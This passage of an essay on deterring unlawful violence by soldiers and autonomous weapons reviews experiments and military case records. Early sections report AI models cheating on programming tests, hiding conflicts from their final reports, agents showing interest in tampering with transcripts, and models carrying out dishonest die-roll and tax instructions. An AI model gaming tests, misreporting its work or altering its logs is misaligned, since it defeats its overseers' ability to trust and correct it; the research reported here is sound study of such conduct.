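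One added instruction worked far better than the auditor. The models were told that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. This supports design-time controls over threats, though the instruction changed two things at once by settling which rule came first and giving the models an honest way to finish. Clear rules of engagement could settle which rule comes first for a weapon, but a commander under fire may not accept a report of conflicting orders.

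What the models said about restraint was a poor guide to how they behaved. In 200 hypothetical dilemmas, GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a dishonest shortcut, and when the researchers asked it to imagine human impulses, it gave moral reasons for 88 of 100 refusals. But it then cheated in 86% of the programming attempts. DeepSeek and Qwen had more often cited the risk of being caught as their reason for refusing, yet they were the two registered cheaters that the auditor did not restrain. Interviewing a weapon's software about the law of war would therefore be a bad way to decide whether to approve it.

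These results count against Zając's doubt that his robot would manipulate the verdict on its own conduct. In 467 cheating attempts, five models recognised the conflict in their reasoning 97% of the time but explained it clearly in only 30% of their final reports. The models could not alter the researchers' logs. Ozer and Nti contrast this with the investigation of a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at the software company Hugging Face, in which at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts.

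### Who refuses a dishonest instruction?

A separate worry is that a machine with nothing to lose will carry out orders that a soldier would refuse. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested a mild version of this in 13 experiments. In the main task, a participant privately sees ten die rolls and is paid for each number reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Nobody checks the reports, so participants can earn more by lying.

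The first experiment assigned 597 people at random to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

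In a second experiment, 801 people chose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern. People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without spelling it out, for example by setting a dial to profit instead of writing "if the roll is 2, report 6".

A commander who tells an autonomous weapon to clear a road by noon may be in a similar position. He can want the result, leave the method to the machine and avoid asking what it will do. Command responsibility depends partly on what he knew, so the vague order may protect him in court as well as let him think well of himself. An army could reduce both problems by making commanders enter explicit limits before launch. In the experiment, though, about a quarter of the people who had to write explicit rules still cheated.

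The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. People did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. In the die-roll task and a second task about taxes, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while machine agents carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task, where lying reduced a payment to the Red Cross.

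Fear of punishment cannot explain why the human agents refused, although the result at first seems to confirm that an agent with nothing to lose refuses less. Nobody threatened to punish the human agents for cheating, and they earned less if they disobeyed. Köbis and colleagues attribute the refusals to the moral cost of acting dishonestly. The result is therefore consistent with Terry and McQuinn's view that people's values can restrain them without a threat, and it suggests that a machine's lack of such values may be more serious than its lack of fear.

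The gap between people and machines widens when an order needs several agents to comply. If three people each have a 40% chance of complying and decide independently, the chance that all three comply is 6%. For three machines at 95% each, it is 86%. The real figures could be very different, because soldiers under orders do not decide independently, and cheating for a few cents is far less serious than shooting prisoners.

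The machine agents were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers also tried to make them refuse. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than a specific prohibition, and the best result came from adding "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances" to the end of the person's instructions. Even this usually failed to eliminate compliance. An army could add such prohibitions to a commander's orders automatically, but its lawyers would have to anticipate each kind of violation.

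### Does accountability make supervisors more careful?

Threatening to punish the people who supervise machines helps only if expecting to answer for a mistake makes them more likely to catch it. The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for other information.

Skitka measured the strength of this tendency in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students did simulated flight tasks, such as watching gauges and pressing a button when a needle entered the red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researcher told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges were always right.

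The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students working without an aid missed 0.18. The aid also gave six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none. The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was really 94%. The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89, so an army could have good reasons to adopt a system that also makes its operators less vigilant.

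Evidence on whether accountability improves performance is mixed. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that it does. But in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights with automated cockpits and found that making some of them accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

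The pilots' own attitudes seemed to matter more. Mosier and colleagues found a difference only afterwards, when they looked at which pilots had internalised a sense of accountability. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tried accountability as a remedy in two groups of people, and they also report their results by who felt accountable. Such comparisons cannot show that feeling accountable caused the better performance, because a conscientious pilot may both feel more accountable and check the instruments more often.

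Pilots, too, already answer to their employers and licensing authorities for their flying. The experiment could add only a little to that accountability, much as Chen could measure only the effect of one more execution in an army that already shot deserters. It suggests that reminding an experienced officer of his liability may achieve little when he is already held accountable, but it does not show that pilots would be just as careful if nobody ever held them responsible.

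A weapon's interface could even weaken the internal sense of responsibility that seemed to matter. Cummings raises this concern about military decision aids in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, but does not test it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. Threatening the operator addresses only the first of these causes. If the screen hides the evidence that a target is civilian, or his unit expects him to approve an attack every twenty seconds, he may miss the mistake however much he fears a court-martial.

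### What an adequate experiment would look like

The people in these experiments risked a few cents or a poor score, and the models wrote programs or picked numbers. Nobody was exhausted, under fire or facing a military court. Two better experiments are possible without endangering anyone.

The first would run the software of an autonomous weapon through simulated missions in which an unlawful attack would help it succeed. Researchers would assign the missions at random to four conditions:

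1. No rule against the attack and no penalty.
2. A clear rule but no penalty.
3. A rule and a described penalty that never follows.
4. A rule and a described penalty that does follow, such as a failed mission or exclusion from later ones.

Each system would have to fly a long series of missions and keep its memory between them, so it could find out whether the threat was real. If only the fourth condition reduced unlawful attacks over time, the penalty itself would be causing the reduction. If the third condition reduced them just as much throughout, the system would be responding to the words. Researchers could then vary the chance of detection, and finally let the system learn that nobody was checking. They should also let it edit its own records, a test that Ozer and Nti propose for programming agents.

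The second experiment needs serving operators who supervise a simulated weapon that sometimes recommends the wrong target. Researchers would tell a random half of them that their own commander will review any wrongful attack they approve and that it will count in their next assessment. The review must really happen, or later participants will hear that it does not. Researchers should repeat the test with operators who are short of sleep and have only seconds to decide. They should also count the lawful attacks that operators reject, because a frightened operator could avoid every wrongful attack by approving nothing.

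Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. The students in Skitka's study followed about 65% of the aid's wrong recommendations. If each operator faced one wrong recommendation, researchers would need about 370 operators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 55%. Giving each operator more wrong recommendations would reduce that number, but not in proportion, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

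No ethics committee would allow researchers to imprison an operator over a simulated death, so the experiment could test only mild penalties, similar to the administrative penalties Dickinson recommends.

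## Case records: what followed when soldiers or automated weapons killed the wrong people

A threat of punishment deters soldiers only if they expect it to be carried out, and they base that expectation partly on what has happened to others. The seven cases in the table include deliberate killings, human mistakes and failures of automated systems. They were chosen because they are well documented, so they cannot be used to estimate how often wrongful killings go unpunished.

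| Case | Deaths | Cause found | Sanction | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Lai, Vietnam, 1968 | Hundreds | Deliberate killing of civilians | One conviction | More training in the law of war |
| Two US Black Hawk helicopters, Iraq, 1994 | 26 | Unclear command, radar crew's mistakes, pilots' misidentification | One court-martial (acquittal), one Article 15 reprimand, nine administrative letters; later, five people barred from their duties for at least three years | Hundreds of corrections, including new rules of engagement and helicopter times on the daily flight order |
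| British Tornado, Kuwait, March 2003 | 2 | Patriot software, rules and training; failed identification signal | None | Identification checks after take-off, better cockpit warnings, closer airspace planning |
| US Navy F/A-18, Iraq, April 2003 | 1 | Patriot units took the jet for a ballistic missile | None | Air Force approval for every Patriot shot; later, new software and training |
| Australian special forces, Afghanistan, 2005–2016 | 39 alleged | Credible evidence of unlawful killing | Two men charged | A special investigator's office |
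| Kunduz hospital, Afghanistan, 2015 | 42 | Human error, process and equipment failures, fatigue | Administrative measures against 16 people | Training for over 9,000 people; no-strike list loaded into aircraft |
| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | 10 | Confirmation bias and a breakdown in process | None | Changes to strike procedures |

### Deliberate killings

At My Lai, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Courts-martial convicted only one soldier, Lieutenant William Calley.

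Australia's case is still open. In 2020 the military's Brereton inquiry found credible evidence that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. It recommended investigating 19 current or former members of the armed forces, according to LiFO's *Ο πιο παρασημοφορημένος εν ζωή στρατιώτης της χώρας κατηγορείται για εγκλήματα πολέμου* (2026). By April 2026 the office set up to investigate had charged two people.

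KIOS's *Australia charges ex‑soldier with 5 war‑crime murders in Afghanistan* (2026) describes both prosecutions. Police accuse Oliver Schulz of shooting an Afghan man in a wheat field in May 2012, and he has pleaded not guilty. They accuse Ben Roberts-Smith, who holds the Victoria Cross, of murdering five unarmed detainees between 2009 and 2012 or ordering subordinates to kill them. He denies it, and repeated the denial in an interview that The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues* (2026) covered in October. In 2023 a judge ruled in a defamation case that he had probably killed four non-combatants unlawfully, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

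That proof will be hard to get. The director of investigations says in News Ghana's *Australia's Most Decorated Living Soldier Charged With Afghan War Crimes* that his team could not reach the crime scenes and has no photographs, bullets or blood evidence from them. So much depends on what other soldiers are willing to say. Some of Roberts-Smith's former comrades gave evidence in the defamation case, and a journalist who covered it told Australian television that several broke down afterwards. Their distress fits the American surveys, in which fewer than half of soldiers said they would report a comrade for killing a civilian.

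Two of the 19 people have been charged, or about 11%, but this rate does not measure a guilty soldier's chance of punishment, because the inquiry only recommended investigating the 19 and neither of the two has yet had a criminal verdict. A soldier in Afghanistan in 2012 could not have known the figure. He could have known that Australia had never charged one of its own with a war crime under its domestic law, since News Ghana describes Roberts-Smith as only the second. The charges against Roberts-Smith came roughly 14 to 17 years after the alleged killings. Even a soldier who expected to be punished that much later would have given the penalty little weight.

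### Mistakes by people: Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015, the crew of an American AC-130U gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan. They mistook it for an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away. The attack killed 42 people (Burns, 2016, *16 blamed for mistakes in deadly U.S. attack on Afghan clinic*).

CENTCOM (2016), the US military command responsible for Afghanistan, published a summary of the investigation, which was led by three generals from outside the country. Their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses and concluded that nobody in the aircraft or on the ground knew the target was a hospital. The American commander in Afghanistan still found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict.

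He did not call this a war crime, because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts". Under Crootof's broader reading of the law, recklessness can be enough, so a court might have asked whether anyone had recklessly ignored the danger. No court did, because the armed forces disciplined all 16 people through administrative measures, which can end a career. They suspended one officer from command, sent seven people letters of reprimand, and ordered counselling for six and retraining for two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016).

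The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 led to no penalties. It killed ten civilians, including seven children. The man it targeted, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he blamed "an aggregate process breakdown" that involved many people.

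Said left any decision on penalties to the chain of command. Two senior commanders recommended improvements to strike operations but no discipline, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice (Baldor, 2021, *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*). The investigation attributed the strike to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes (Babb, 2021, *US Military Will Not Punish Personnel Over Deadly Errant Strike in Kabul*).

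The Kunduz attack led to 16 sanctions and the Kabul attack to none, though both began with a mistaken identification. The official findings offer a reason for the difference. The commander in Afghanistan found that people had broken rules at Kunduz, while Said found no such violation in Kabul. Punishing people for breaking rules, regardless of the number of deaths, is fair and gives soldiers a reason to follow the rules. But in both cases the armed forces themselves decided whether anyone had broken a rule. Human Rights Watch (2021) accuses the Defense Department of repeatedly failing to respond to civilian harm. It also cites a 2019 strike in Baghouz, Syria, that journalists uncovered before the department disclosed it.

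Fear of punishment cannot deter people from attacking a hospital they do not know is there. It could only have made the gunship's crew check more carefully, and the experiments with airline pilots give mixed support at best for the idea that accountability makes people more careful.

### The two Black Hawks

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq shot down two American helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, describes the sequence:

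1. The pilots detected two helicopters and could not identify them electronically.
2. They twice told the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other planes, about the contacts. The crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area but did not say so.
3. Each pilot flew past the helicopters once, probably too fast and too far away to see their markings.
4. The lead pilot decided that they were Iraqi Hinds. His wingman could not identify them but did not tell him so.
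5. Each pilot fired one missile.

The military investigated 14 officers. A court-martial tried and acquitted one of them, who had supervised the AWACS controllers. Another received a reprimand under Article 15, and nine, including the two pilots who fired, received administrative letters. Stronger measures came only after the Air Force's chief of staff reviewed the case and found that several people's performance evaluations did not reflect their failures. He disqualified both pilots from aviation service for three years and barred three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least as long.

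In this case, better discipline might well have saved lives. A week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an instruction to break off their pursuit of an Iraqi aircraft. The director of operations then reminded pilots to report unknown aircraft to an AWACS officer with authority to stop an attack. The two pilots did not contact that officer on 14 April. Officials told GAO that discipline among the F-15 pilots was poor and that the pilots had no reason to hurry, because the helicopters threatened nobody. A penalty after the first incident might have achieved more than a reminder, though it would not have corrected the AWACS crew's failure to speak up.

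GAO found no evidence that senior officers had improperly influenced the choice of charges. But the Defense Department refused to let it interview the officers who made those decisions, so GAO could not rule out such influence.

### The Patriot batteries

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, it needs an operator's permission to fire. In automatic mode, it fits the definition of an autonomous weapon because it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two allied aircraft.

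The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radar, and its crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributory factors. The software's criteria for such missiles were based on types from all over the world, and so broad that a landing aircraft could meet them. The Tornado's automatic identification signal had failed, probably without any warning in the cockpit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew knew little about what else was in the air.

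The army had also trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and the training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft. The crew had little time to question the software, about a minute by the British estimate and less than ten seconds according to an American review. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and that nobody was charged or disciplined.

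After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by the engineering psychologist who led the Army's study of the human factors behind the two incidents, explains how this precaution contributed to the next death. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

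According to the official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre instead ordered the launch after two batteries had apparently confirmed each other's mistake. The difference matters for deterrence because, if Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire, so there was no decision for a threat of punishment to influence.

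An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because it thought he could still have stopped the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and attributed it to hindsight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want any disciplinary action and told the newspaper that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. His response is a counterexample to Danaher's claim that people look for someone to blame, although few bereaved parents have his experience of combat.

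### Who could have prevented the Patriot deaths?

The two mistakes made up 18% of the Patriot's engagements, but a far smaller share of the flights it could have attacked. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by independent advisers to the Pentagon, counts about 41,000 allied flights during the campaign, or one mistake per 20,500 flights. By the rule for clean tests, engineers would need about 61,500 flights without an error to show that the rate was lower than that. This rate is rough, because one flight could pass several batteries and others passed none. But it shows why a system that performs well in tests can still kill allies in a war where friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles.

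But the fault was foreseeable. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying targets. Neither the software upgrades nor the training dealt with this properly. After the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army encouraged crews to trust it without question. Hawley had warned about such problems in a 1992 paper, so he has some interest in finding that the Army should have listened. However, the Defense Science Board also criticised the reliance on automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust the software.

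Corn's idea of procurement responsibility seems to fit this case, since officials had test results that pointed to the danger. But Hawley traces the failure to concept developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders over about 25 years, during which the Patriot gradually became more automated. A prosecutor would struggle to find a single approval by one official that caused the two shootdowns.

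The investigators could read the Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad. This would have been harder with a weapon that had learned its criteria from data.

### Did the changes work?

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units made no further mistakes in that campaign, but they also never fired again. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the restriction would have been dangerous if Iraq had launched more of them. In 2017, according to Hawley, the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot.

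Technical and training changes came more slowly. The Army developed new software and tested a larger command post, where more people would share the decision to fire. During those tests, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. Training improved as instructors began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that it was still too short. Soldiers also moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

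Aircraft are still mistaken for missiles. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine. Both crew members ejected safely.

One remedy after Kunduz was to load the list of protected sites into American aircraft in Afghanistan before takeoff, so that crews did not have to receive it by radio in flight. This is a design-time control, like the list of prohibitions in Arkin's ethical governor, except that a person still has to consult the aircraft's list. No published comparison shows whether this change or the 16 sanctions did more to prevent another such attack.

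AI developers responded similarly in 2026, when some of their agents exceeded the authority they had been given. They paused some training and added safeguards.

### Is punishment certain enough to deter?

Kunduz, Kabul and the shootdowns are weak evidence about whether fear of punishment restrains soldiers from unlawful violence, because the people involved did not intend to kill civilians or allies. In these cases the armed forces responded to human and automated failures in much the same way, with new procedures and mild penalties or none. An army that hands such decisions to a machine loses little deterrence, though it may lose a person who would have noticed the mistake.

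My Lai and the Australian cases give soldiers little reason to expect punishment. A rough calculation shows how the chance of punishment can easily be too small to deter them. Suppose a killing has one witness, who has a 44% chance of reporting it, as in the 2006 survey of American soldiers. Suppose also that one report in five leads to a trial and half of trials end in conviction (both figures are invented). The chance of punishment is then 4.4%, just under the 5% needed to deter a soldier who would gain 5 units from the crime and lose 100 if punished.

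The threat of punishment may not be empty, however. A killing that an army prosecutes promptly may never cause a scandal or a public inquiry, so famous cases probably make enforcement look weaker than it is. Soldiers may also overestimate their chances of being caught, which would help explain why those Bell surveyed took military law seriously. For example, a soldier who has often seen comrades lose pay for small offences may expect a harsher punishment for a serious one.

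The premise is therefore most credible for conduct that superiors can easily observe and want to stop, and least credible for the killing of a prisoner in a remote village. A weapon that records its attacks could make punishment more likely in such places, at least for the commander who gave the order. The British investigators of the Tornado's loss had its data recorder and wreckage, whereas the Australian investigators have neither bullets nor photographs. But a recording helps only if someone who does not answer to that commander can obtain it.
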